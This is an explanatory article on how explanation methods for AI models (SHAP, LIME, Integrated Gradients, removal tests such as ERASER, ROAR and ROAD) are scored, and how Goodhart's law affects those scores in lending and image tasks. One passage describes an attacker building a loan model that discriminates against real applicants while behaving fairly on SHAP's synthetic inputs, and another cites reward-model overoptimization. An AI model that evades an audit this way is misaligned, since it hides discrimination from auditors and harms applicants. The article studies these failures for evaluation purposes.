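# Goodhart's law and AI explanations: why methods that score well can fail the decisions people base on them

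## What explanations of AI models are for and how they are scored

An explanation method takes an AI model, and usually one input to that model, and returns something meant to show why the model behaves as it does. People want such methods because accurate models are often too complicated to understand by reading them. A model that estimates whether a borrower will default may combine hundreds of decision trees or use a neural network with millions of numerical settings. Its developers can look up every setting and still not know why it turned down a particular applicant.

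Explanations have become routine in lending, partly because the law requires them. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders that refuse credit to tell the applicant the "principal reasons". Lenders commonly comply by running an explanation method and listing the features it ranks highest, according to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon et al., 2024). US regulators withdrew their guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but lenders must still give reasons, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026). In the United Kingdom, 75% of the financial firms that answered a Bank of England survey already used AI (*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, 2024). Of those using AI, 81% used some explanation method, according to a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood,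 *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*.

### Feature attributions and sparse autoencoders

Most of these lenders use feature attributions. A feature is one item of the input, such as an applicant's income or the number of missed payments. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to the model's output. For a refused loan, the attribution might give a large number to a high card balance, a small one to a short time in the current job, and a negative one to a good income, which lowered the estimated risk.

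Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, sort the common methods for producing such numbers into two groups. Some methods use only the model's behaviour close to the input. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the complicated one near a single application and takes the numbers from the simple model. Other methods compare the application with inputs that may be far from it. The best known of these is SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Roughly, it switches the features from the comparison values to the applicant's values, one at a time and in every possible order, and averages the change each feature makes to the model's output.

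When a neural network processes an input, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, and a single number seldom corresponds to anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite these numbers as a combination of a few active units, and researchers hope that each unit stands for one concept. Suppose a lender had a language model read the letters that applicants attach to their forms. One unit might become active whenever a letter mentions medical debt, and a developer who noticed this could then ask whether that unit affects the decision. Attributions are little help here, because they assign numbers to the words of the letter and leave out what the model computes from them.

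### Four uses of an explanation

A lender might use a model to estimate the probability of default from a loan application, and refuse anyone whose estimate is above a threshold. At least four people might want an explanation of a refusal, for different reasons.

The applicant wants to know what to change to get approved in the future. Researchers call this path to approval recourse. An explanation helps if it points to something the applicant can change, and if changing it would bring the estimated risk below the threshold. It also helps if it points to a mistake in the record that the applicant can have corrected.

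An auditor wants to know whether a model uses a feature it should ignore. In many countries, lenders may not use gender to assess credit risk, and the US began requiring lenders to give reasons partly in the belief that those who must explain themselves will discriminate less. Similarly, a medical model may predict disease from a watermark on the X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues define the auditor's task as finding out whether the model's output responds to the suspect feature at all.

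A credit officer has to decide whether to accept a model's prediction or overrule it. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) describes an officer who receives SHAP values for twenty features, cannot make sense of them, and ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending. It also warns that a convincing explanation can lead someone to follow a bad prediction.

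Finally, a developer wants to repair the model. Cheon and colleagues trained a model on public credit data and found a rejected applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 for whom the only change in income that would win approval was a drop of 581 or more. Another applicant was using 99% of the available credit and would have been approved at 66%, but not at 55%. A developer would want to know about both cases, since few lenders intend to favor applicants for earning less.

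Each of these is an end-task, the concrete question or decision for which someone uses an explanation. The list could be longer. Martens and colleagues name five purposes, including getting people to accept an AI system, which an explanation could achieve without being accurate. FinRegLab, a research organisation that studies financial technology, points out that lenders must know what drives predictions for groups of applicants and for the model as a whole, as well as for a single applicant.

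An explanation can serve one end-task well and fail at another. In one case from Cheon and colleagues, the four features with the largest SHAP values included the applicant's age and the share of available credit in use. An auditor checking whether age counts against people would find this informative, but the applicant would not, because nobody can change their age and no feasible change in credit use would have led to approval. Only two features could have led to approval if changed alone, monthly income and whether the person held multiple credit lines, and neither was among the four.

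### Why explanations need scores

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a real model's decision about a real applicant, so a proposed explanation can't be checked against it.

Scoring explanations is difficult partly because "the right answer" can mean two things. Martens and colleagues distinguish asking why a system denied an applicant credit from asking why the applicant is not creditworthy. The second question is about the world, and a model may predict default well while getting its causes wrong. Explanation methods address the first question, so *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines the true explanation as the features that influence the prediction, even when the model relies on a correlation that it should not.

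Even this narrower truth is hard to establish. The obvious experiment is to remove a feature and see what changes, but a loan model cannot score an application with a missing value. Someone has to fill in a substitute, and the result may be an application unlike any in the model's training data, so the experiment partly measures how the model responds to unusual data. Interactions between features add another difficulty. Suppose a short credit history and a high card balance raise the estimated risk only when they occur together. The lender can establish this with certainty by running the model, but no experiment can determine how much of the increase belongs to each feature. SHAP would split it equally, which is reasonable but only a convention.

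When the correct explanation is unknown, some researchers check whether different explanation methods agree, or whether experts find their output plausible. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) calls this circular because it rewards methods for resembling one another, whether or not any of them has found what the model relies on. *AGOP-IxG* and *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework* instead use artificial datasets in which each feature's contribution is known by construction. This gives a correct answer to compare with, but only for problems simple enough to construct, and a method that does well on them may still do badly on actual loan files.

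To test the end-task directly, a lender could send different kinds of notice to different applicants, wait a year, and count how many of them win approval when they reapply. This is slow and expensive, and it has to be repeated for the auditor, the credit officer and the developer. So researchers mostly use a proxy, something they can measure in place of the goal they care about. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford assessed tools that seven technology companies offer to lenders, along with open-source ones such as SHAP, for fidelity, consistency and usability. People use such proxies as scores to choose between explanation methods, but the scores can disagree. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three well-known scores, all intended to measure how accurately an explanation reflects the model, can rank the same two explanations in opposite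 orders.

### Goodhart's law and two ways for a score to fail

The standard warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they adopted targets for the quantity of money. Each country tended to pick, from several measures of that quantity, the one that had shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of the relationships between these measures and national income had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

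The British economist Charles Goodhart observed at a conference in Sydney in July 1975 that a statistical pattern, however steady it has been, tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, identifies his paper, "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its more familiar form in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart never meant his 1975 remark as a theory, and he calls it a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation in a later recollection, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018).

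Goodhart's law applies when a score tracked the end-task well enough until people began to select or tune explanation methods for a high score. People now invoke the law for almost any measure that disappoints, including scores that never tracked the end-task. That is a different failure, because selecting or tuning for the score did not cause it.

A procedure for writing loan refusal notices, proposed by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, shows how a score can be wrong from the start. The procedure takes the difference in estimated risk between the applicant and an approved profile, divides it among several factors using a relative of SHAP, and names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to scoring each possible notice by the average share of the factors it names. They imagine an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high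 credit use add 4 points of risk, but only in combination. Past delinquency adds 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The procedure gives the two interacting factors 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons names delinquency and inquiries, which average 2.75. A notice naming delinquency and credit use would score lower, at 2.5.

Yet an applicant who fixed both items on the losing notice would remove 7 points of risk, against 5.5 for the winner. If the figure for credit use were simply an error, the winning notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Nobody has tuned anything here. The score measures how to divide responsibility, and the applicant needs to know what to fix. (Scoring each factor by what its correction alone would achieve is no cure-all either, as Shanklin and colleagues point out. If either of two problems is enough to trigger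 a penalty, fixing one of them achieves nothing, and such a score would overlook both.)

Cheon and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on a standard set of home-equity credit records and listed the top four SHAP features for every refused applicant. In 77.3% of cases, the list contained no feature that could lead to approval if the applicant changed it alone. That figure overstates SHAP's failure, because only 41.0% of refused applicants had any such feature. The list included one for 22.7% of refused applicants, so SHAP left out every such feature for close to half of the people whom a better list could have helped.

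An invented example shows how a score can fail once methods are selected to maximize it. Suppose a lender scores its denial notices by resetting the features they name to typical values and recording how far the estimated risk falls. It tries five existing methods and finds that applicants who receive notices from the higher-scoring ones more often win approval later. The lender's engineers then generate thousands of variants of the best method and keep the one that scores highest. This variant names odd combinations of features, and resetting them produces applications that no person could submit, such as one from a 22-year-old with twenty years of credit history. The model's training data included no such applications, and its risk estimate happens to drop sharply for them, which raises the score but leaves applicants no better off than before.

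*Embedded Agency (2019)*, an essay on the theory of goal-directed systems, calls this pattern *extremal* Goodhart, in which a proxy works for typical cases but hard optimisation leads to cases where it doesn't. A proxy can also fail on ordinary inputs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization (2022)*, a study of models trained to predict how people would rate an answer, gives answer length as an example. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are often long, but selecting for length makes answers longer without making them more informative.

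El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), which reviews earlier attempts to formalise the law, notes that it does not hold under some conditions. So a score does not necessarily become a bad measure when people optimise it.

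The two failures call for different checks. A lender can discover that a score doesn't track the end-task by comparing the two once, before adopting the score. If methods are later tuned to the score, the lender would have to repeat the comparison on the tuned methods. A high-scoring method that turns out to be useless is not by itself evidence of Goodhart's law, because the score may never have tracked the end-task.

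Researchers disagree about what a trustworthy score should be based on. Some would trust an explanation method if it satisfies axioms, mathematical rules that any sensible division of the model's output among its features should obey. Others would judge an explanation by its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the way the model reaches its output, which they believe experiments on the model can measure. A third group would judge an explanation by whether people do better at their task with it than they would without it.

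## The case for judging explanations by axioms

Suppose an image model labels a photograph "cabbage butterfly", and an explanation method marks both the butterfly and the leaf it sits on as important. The method may be wrong, or the model may have learned to recognise this butterfly partly by the leaf, in which case the explanation is accurate and the model is at fault. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a similar picture to criticise a common experiment, which measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box someone has drawn around the object. The explanation would get a lower score in both cases.

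Altering the picture does not solve the problem. If the model's confidence falls when someone randomly changes the highest-ranked pixels, it may be only because the input has become unusual, as with altered loan applications. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no experiment they could think of could separate a bad explanation from a bad model or from the side effects of altering the input. So they instead listed properties that any reasonable attribution should have and derived a method from them.

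They borrowed the idea from economics, where dividing a shared bill raises the same difficulty. When several towns build one water system, no experiment can show each town's true share of the cost. The towns can still agree that the charges should add up to the bill and that a town that adds nothing to the cost should pay nothing. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley showed that a few rules of this kind leave only one way to divide the bill.

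Axioms also have an advantage over experimental scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that a statement such as "this method satisfies completeness" is a theorem, so it holds for every model and dataset. Even if someone searches through thousands of variants, as the lender did in the earlier example, a method proven to satisfy an axiom will still satisfy it on new applications. Goodhart's law is therefore a smaller worry here than the risk that the axioms never matched what people need from an explanation.

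### What the axioms require

Some axioms rule out explanation methods with plain defects. One obvious method with such a defect measures a feature's importance by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes slightly. If a score rises from 0 to 1 as its only feature rises from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1, the gradient is zero when the feature equals 2, even though the whole score is due to that feature. Sundararajan and colleagues exclude such cases with an axiom called sensitivity, which requires that if two inputs differ in one feature and get different outputs, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution.

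They also require that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that Deep SHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, breaks this rule. The paper uses a model that multiplies three features, and compares an input where all three equal 1 with one where all three equal 0. If the network multiplies the first two features first, Deep SHAP gives the features 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it multiplies the last two first, they get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, even though the order doesn't change any prediction.

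The two axioms that matter most for the rest of the argument are completeness and linearity. Both need something to compare the input with. The reference distribution supplies it, and may consist of all past applicants or of a single input, such as an all-black image. Write f for the model, x for the input and φⱼ for the attribution of feature j. A method is complete if, for every model, input and reference distribution,

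φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − E f(X),

where X is an input drawn from the reference distribution and E means the average. If a model puts an applicant's risk of default at 12% and the average for past applicants is 5%, the attributions must add up to 7 percentage points. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this clearly desirable when people use the number itself, as an insurer does in setting a premium.

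Linearity concerns models without interactions, where f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). In the form that Bilodeau and colleagues use, each feature must get the attribution that its own function would get if it were the whole model. (Sundararajan and colleagues use a stronger form: for a weighted sum of any two models, the attributions must be the same weighted sum of the two models' attributions.)

Completeness and linearity together determine the attributions in any model without interactions. In a model with one feature, completeness requires that feature's attribution to be fⱼ(xⱼ) − E fⱼ(Xⱼ). A model without interactions is a sum of such one-feature models, so linearity gives each feature the same attribution in the full model. If each missed payment adds 2 points of risk, and an applicant has missed three payments where the average is one, missed payments get 4 points. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian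 and colleagues (2020) reject Shapley values as a general solution in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, but even they agree that the values fit intuition for models like this. Attributions are harder to settle when features interact.

### SHAP and Integrated Gradients

Shapley's rule needs a value function v, which gives the model's output when only some features are "known". A common choice takes the features in a set S from the input, fills in the others from the reference distribution, and averages the output. The attribution of feature i is then

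φᵢ = Σ (s! (n − s − 1)! / n!) × (v(S with i added) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and s is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. So the formula computes the average over orders described earlier.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made this the basis of SHAP. They showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction as a sum of one number per feature. They claimed that, among explanations of this form, only Shapley values have three properties: local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy is their version of completeness. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least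 as much as before, whichever other features are present, the feature's attribution does not fall.

The claim needs one more axiom, symmetry, which requires equal attributions for features that make equal contributions. Lundberg and Lee thought they could leave it out, but Sundararajan and Najmi pointed out that a method that always adds the features in one fixed order has the other three properties and gives different answers from Shapley's. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a full proof that the result holds once symmetry is included. The extra axiom is easy to accept, since few people would want an attribution that depends on the order of the columns in a spreadsheet.

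Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues derived, changes all the features together. It moves in a straight line from a reference input r to the input x and adds up the gradients along the way:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − rⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (r + α(x − r)) dα.

With several reference inputs, the developer averages the results. A computer approximates the integral with a sum of 20 to 300 gradients. If the attributions don't add up to roughly the total that completeness requires, the developer should use more gradients. The method needs gradients, so it doesn't work for the ensembles of decision trees that many lenders use.

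Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that, of all methods that add up gradients along a single path, only the one that uses a straight path always treats interchangeable features alike. Other researchers then found curved paths that do so too, because a path can run straight when two features have equal values and bend when they don't. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) repaired the argument by also requiring that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, not change the attributions. They proved three more uniqueness results from other sets of axioms.

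### One model and two correct answers

Both methods are complete and linear, and each is the only method to satisfy some reasonable list of axioms. They can still disagree, even on a model as small as f = x₁·x₂². The output rises from 0 at the single reference input, (0, 0), to 1 at the input being explained, (1, 1), so each method's attributions to x₁ and x₂ must add up to 1.

Shapley values average each feature's credit over the two orders in which the features can change. If x₁ changes first, the output stays at 0 because x₂ is still 0. Changing x₂ then raises the output to 1, so x₂ gets all the credit. If x₂ changes first, x₁ gets all the credit. Each feature therefore gets 1/2.

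Integrated Gradients integrates the gradient for each input along the points (α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient for x₁ is x₂², which equals α² on this line and integrates to 1/3. The gradient for x₂ is 2x₁x₂, which equals 2α² and integrates to 2/3.

The answers fit different questions. For someone who can only switch features on and off, x₁ and x₂ are equivalent, since setting either to 0 makes the output 0. Someone who can make small changes will find that x₂ matters twice as much: near (1, 1), a 1% cut in x₁ lowers the output by about 1%, and a 1% cut in x₂ lowers it by about 2%. The two methods also define symmetry differently. Shapley's version compares what the features contribute when switched on, which is the same for both features here. The version for Integrated Gradients applies only if swapping the features leaves the model unchanged, and swapping them here would turn x₁·x₂²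 into x₂·x₁².

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think the equal split ignores the structure of the model. Their example is the model x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. When both features are 2 units above the reference, Shapley values still divide the credit equally, while Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a share of 100/101. Intuition is less help with a model that returns the smaller of its two inputs. At (1, 3), with (0, 0) as the reference, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first feature and Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

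Sundararajan and Najmi trace such disagreements to the axioms the two methods do not share. One of these, proportionality, requires that when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero, the features share the credit in proportion to their size. Suppose a penalty equals the cube of an applicant's total debt, and the applicant owes 5 on one card and 1 on another. Integrated Gradients divides the penalty of 216 into 180 and 36, the same five-to-one ratio as the debts, while Shapley values give 170 and 46. Proportionality seems right for two debts in the same currency, but it has no obvious meaning for a model that adds a debt to an age.

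### The choice of reference distribution

Changing the reference can affect an explanation more than changing the method. In the model x₁·x₂², if the reference is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), x₁ has the same value in the input and the reference, so both methods give x₂ all the credit. If the reference is (0, 1), they give it all to x₁. The model and input are the same in each case, and all of these attributions are complete.

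Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to pick a reference that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image for a model that recognises objects. They admit that an image of random noise would also qualify. With a black reference, Integrated Gradients gives black pixels an attribution of zero even if the model identifies a black cat by its colour, because the method multiplies by the difference between the input and the reference.

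Researchers have tried to make the choice of reference less arbitrary. *FRInGe* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that one common remedy is to average over many references drawn from the data. It also reports that in particle physics, averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than a reference of zeros. *FRInGe* instead defines the reference as the state in which the model's output is as uncertain as possible between its answers. Averaging still requires choosing which data to use. SHAP software usually fills in features from a limited sample of the data, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that drawing a new sample can change the explanation of the same prediction. Some versions save time by summarising the data as clusters, but they then estimate a different quantity.

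Defenders of these methods reply that an explanation should depend on the comparison. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, draw on psychology research that treats explanations as contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. On this view, the reference distribution specifies the alternative. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which compares several references on a simple model of chaotic flow, likewise concludes that each reference corresponds to a different question. In Sundararajan and Najmi's lending example, an applicant who wants to know what to change could be compared with someone of the same age. Age then gets an attribution of zero, and the explanation includes only things the applicant can change.

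This is a good reply when someone has a definite question, but it also means that one explanation cannot serve everybody. An auditor who wants to know whether the model penalises older applicants would learn nothing from the comparison that helps the applicant, because age would get a score of zero however heavily the model relied on it. If the lender chooses the reference, it can make an awkward feature disappear from the explanation without violating any axiom.

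### Which Shapley value to use

Shapley's theorem applies once someone has chosen a value function, but it does not determine which one to choose. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that this makes the usual appeal to uniqueness meaningless, because researchers have used many value functions, each with its own "unique" answer.

The main dispute is about correlated features. Suppose half of a lender's past applicants are female nurses and the other half are male drivers. The model ignores gender and adds 4 points of risk for nurses. The average applicant gets 2 points, so the attributions for a nurse must add up to the remaining 2. An *interventional* value function fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones, so it sometimes combines "man" with "nurse". Changing gender alone never changes the output, so gender gets 0 points and occupation gets 2. A *conditional* value function averages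 only over past applicants who match the known features. Learning either that the applicant is a woman or that she is a nurse raises the expected addition from 2 to 4, so gender and occupation get 1 point each.

Sundararajan and Najmi consider the conditional answer a serious error, because an auditor might conclude that the model uses gender. They found the same problem in real data on 442 diabetes patients, where the conditional version gave non-zero attributions to the seven of ten features that their model ignored. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical attributions, because no two patients shared an exact value any more. In such cases the axioms still hold for the conditional value function but not for the model, which is what people want explained.

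Kumar and colleagues note that others see the same behaviour as an advantage. A lender can discriminate by neighbourhood without looking at race, and a conditional attribution can reveal this. Conditional attributions also depend on which features are included. Removing gender from the example doubles occupation's attribution without changing any prediction.

The interventional version avoids these problems by running the model on combinations of feature values that never occur. Its attributions therefore depend partly on how the model treats impossible applicants, and Kumar and colleagues describe how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker builds a model that discriminates against real applicants but behaves fairly on the artificial ones that SHAP creates, so the explanations don't reveal the discrimination. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional value function, but their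 widely applicable Kernel SHAP treats features as independent to save computation. Kumar and colleagues observe that this in effect gives the interventional version.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. An auditor who asks whether the model responds to gender needs an attribution that is true to the model, while someone who studies how gender and risk are related in the population needs one that is true to the data. This seems correct, but it gives up much of the original promise, which was that the axioms, rather than the end-task, would determine the method.

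### Whether the axioms suit explanation

Kumar and colleagues also question the axioms themselves. Shapley's result depends on additivity, which requires the attributions for the sum of two value functions to equal the sum of their separate attributions. Without additivity, other ways of dividing the credit become possible. Additivity makes sense for models that are sums, but they see little reason to want it elsewhere. In a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero, Shapley values always divide the output equally. If three features have the values 10, 1 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 1/3.

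They give an even simpler example of how an attribution can mislead someone who wants to act on it. Let the output be 2 − (x − 1)², where x varies around an average of 0 with a variance of 1. The average output is 0. A person with x = 1 has the highest possible score, 2, and the feature gets an attribution of 2. Seeing a large positive number for a feature that is already above average, the person might try to increase it further, and the score would fall. (Bilodeau and colleagues prove a much more general result of this kind, which a later section takes up.)

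Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, blame the value function and want to keep Shapley's formula. In one of their examples, two features, x₁ and x₂, each equal 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. If x₁ = 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. If x₁ = 0, the output is −2 or 2, depending on x₂. For the input (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the prediction, yet SHAP gives it 0 and gives x₂ 0.5. They propose a different value function, drawing on a logical account of which features are enough to fix a prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) extends the criticism to models with continuous inputs and outputs.

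A defender could answer that SHAP addresses a different question, which is why the output is above average. The feature x₂ does help to explain this, because learning only that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output from the average of 0.5 to 1.5. But a user who reads a SHAP value of 0 as "this feature made no difference" will be wrong about x₁, and SHAP owes much of its popularity to the hope that people can read its numbers this simply.

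Sarpong and Commey use such disputes to make a more modest case for axioms. They argue that when two methods disagree, it usually makes no sense to ask which is correct, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. Every attribution rests on assumptions, so they offer a ten-item checklist for reporting them, including the value function and the reference. Researchers who followed it would know why their explanations differ, but a credit officer deciding on an application would still have to choose one.

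Others are revising the list of axioms. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, drop linearity and keep Shapley's other requirements. They object that too many different value functions lead to the same Shapley values. With ten features, a value function can assign 1,023 separate numbers to the possible sets of known features, and Shapley's formula reduces them to ten. Any list of ten numbers must lose information, but dropping linearity allows more choice about what to lose. To show that their methods could be an improvement, Li and colleagues added features in order of attribution and measured how quickly the output recovered, which is the kind of test that Sundararajan and colleagues had turned to axioms to avoid.

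## The case for judging explanations by faithfulness tests

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a developer could train a second model to imitate the explanations people write, and readers might find its output persuasive even though nothing connects it to the calculations of the model being explained.

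Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge believes the explanation gives the model's real reasons, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst kind, because an implausible one would at least make the judge suspicious.

### Why human approval cannot measure faithfulness

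Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not use human judgement at all, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also reject comparing explanations with evidence that people have marked as relevant, because a faithful explanation would get a low score whenever the model relied on something else, as in the example of the box drawn around the butterfly.

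Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, show that such comparisons can give correct explanations a low score. They used a model that recognises handwritten digits by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the results, so each pixel's contribution is known exactly. They scored its explanations by how often the most important pixel fell inside a box around the digit, which was 100% of the time. Then they changed the weights so that the top left corner of the image contributed most to every answer. This raised the model's output for every answer equally, so its predictions stayed the same and its accuracy remained at 79.51%. The explanations still gave each pixel's exact contribution, but their score fell to 0%.

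People can make better decisions with an explanation that is unfaithful to the model, so measuring their decisions doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights parts of a text. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights more and so make better decisions, although none of the highlights reflects what the model relied on.

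### Removal tests

The alternative is to experiment on the model. A feature attribution implies that some features matter more than others. In a removal test, the developer checks this by deleting the features with the highest attributions and measuring how far the model's confidence falls. A large fall supports the explanation. The developer can also delete everything except those features, in which case the confidence should stay close to its level on the full input.

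DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these two experiments into scores that researchers still use. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. Write x for the text, r for the words that the explanation marks as important, and m for the probability that the model gives to the answer it chose for the full text. Then

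comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r).

An explanation scores well when its comprehensiveness is high and its sufficiency is low. Despite the name, low sufficiency means the model loses little confidence when it receives only the marked words.

Suppose a model reads the review "The plot drags, but the acting is moving and wonderful" and gives it a 0.90 probability of being positive. The table shows invented scores for three possible explanations.

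| Words marked as important | Probability without them | Probability with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| moving, wonderful | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.65 | −0.07 |
| plot, acting | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.38 |

Marking only "wonderful" gives good sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness, because "moving" is enough to keep the prediction positive. An explanation must include both words to score well on both measures. The negative values mean the model is more confident without the complaint about the plot.

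Anyone comparing sufficiency across papers should check the sign. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, subtract in the opposite order so that higher is better, which would give "plot, acting" a sufficiency of −0.38. (They also show that people can game both scores, which a later section takes up.)

Comprehensiveness tends to rise with the number of words removed, so DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results. They also score a random ranking of words, which any real explanation method should beat. On film reviews, LIME scored 0.187 on comprehensiveness against 0.058 for the random ranking, and 0.093 on sufficiency against 0.330.

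They also used the network's attention weights, which it uses to combine information from different words, as an explanation. These agreed more closely than LIME did with the evidence people had marked, scoring 0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect agreement. But their comprehensiveness was only 0.129. Someone choosing by human agreement would have picked attention weights, even though removing the words LIME ranked highest affected the model more.

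### Inputs unlike the training data

Removing "moving" and "wonderful" from the review leaves "The plot drags, but the acting is and", which no reviewer would write. The model's confidence could fall just because the text is strange, and this is one of the difficulties that led Sundararajan and colleagues to use axioms.

The problem can even reverse a comparison. Wang and Wang tested GradCAM, a method that marks the regions of an image to which a network's last layers respond. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell faster when they removed random pixels than when they removed the ones GradCAM ranked highest. A random ranking doesn't explain the network better than GradCAM does, so the likely cause is that holes scattered over a whole image make it look stranger than a few large ones do.

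Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. The researcher uses the explanation method to rank the pixels in every training and test image, then replaces the highest-ranked share with a uniform average colour. The researcher then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The new network was trained on such images, so a fall in accuracy should mean that the missing pixels contained useful information.

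In their ImageNet experiments, a standard network classified 76.68% of intact images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop was therefore because the altered images looked unfamiliar to the first network.

Hooker and colleagues also made an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they had removed all twelve useless features.

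They then applied ROAR to 18 explanation methods on three image collections, which required 540 altered datasets and five networks for each. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than a random ranking, and often did worse. Two methods that combine explanations of several noisy copies of an image, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. People who favour experiments saw the result for Integrated Gradients as a good argument against relying on axioms, since the method satisfies every axiom its inventors asked for.

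But ROAR tests a different model from the one the explanation describes, which is a serious weakness. Suppose a network recognises zebras only by their stripes, and the explanation correctly marks the stripes. A new network trained on images without the stripes can learn to recognise zebras by their shape, so accuracy stays high and the correct explanation gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of redundant features, but they argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence for an explanation. They test several levels of removal to catch redundancy.

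Retraining can also penalize a good explanation, because the network can learn from where pixels were removed. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, imagine a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, and removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained network can infer the answer from the position of the hole, so accuracy stays high and the explanation again gets a bad score.

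Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each hole with slightly noisy values estimated from the surrounding pixels, which makes the hole hard to detect. It needs no retraining and up to 99% less computation. Its rankings of explanation methods also depend less on whether the researcher removes the most important or the least important pixels first. But ROAD still has biases. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found that blurring an explanation often improves its ROAR score, even though blurring cannot add information about the model, and reported a similar pattern with ROAD.

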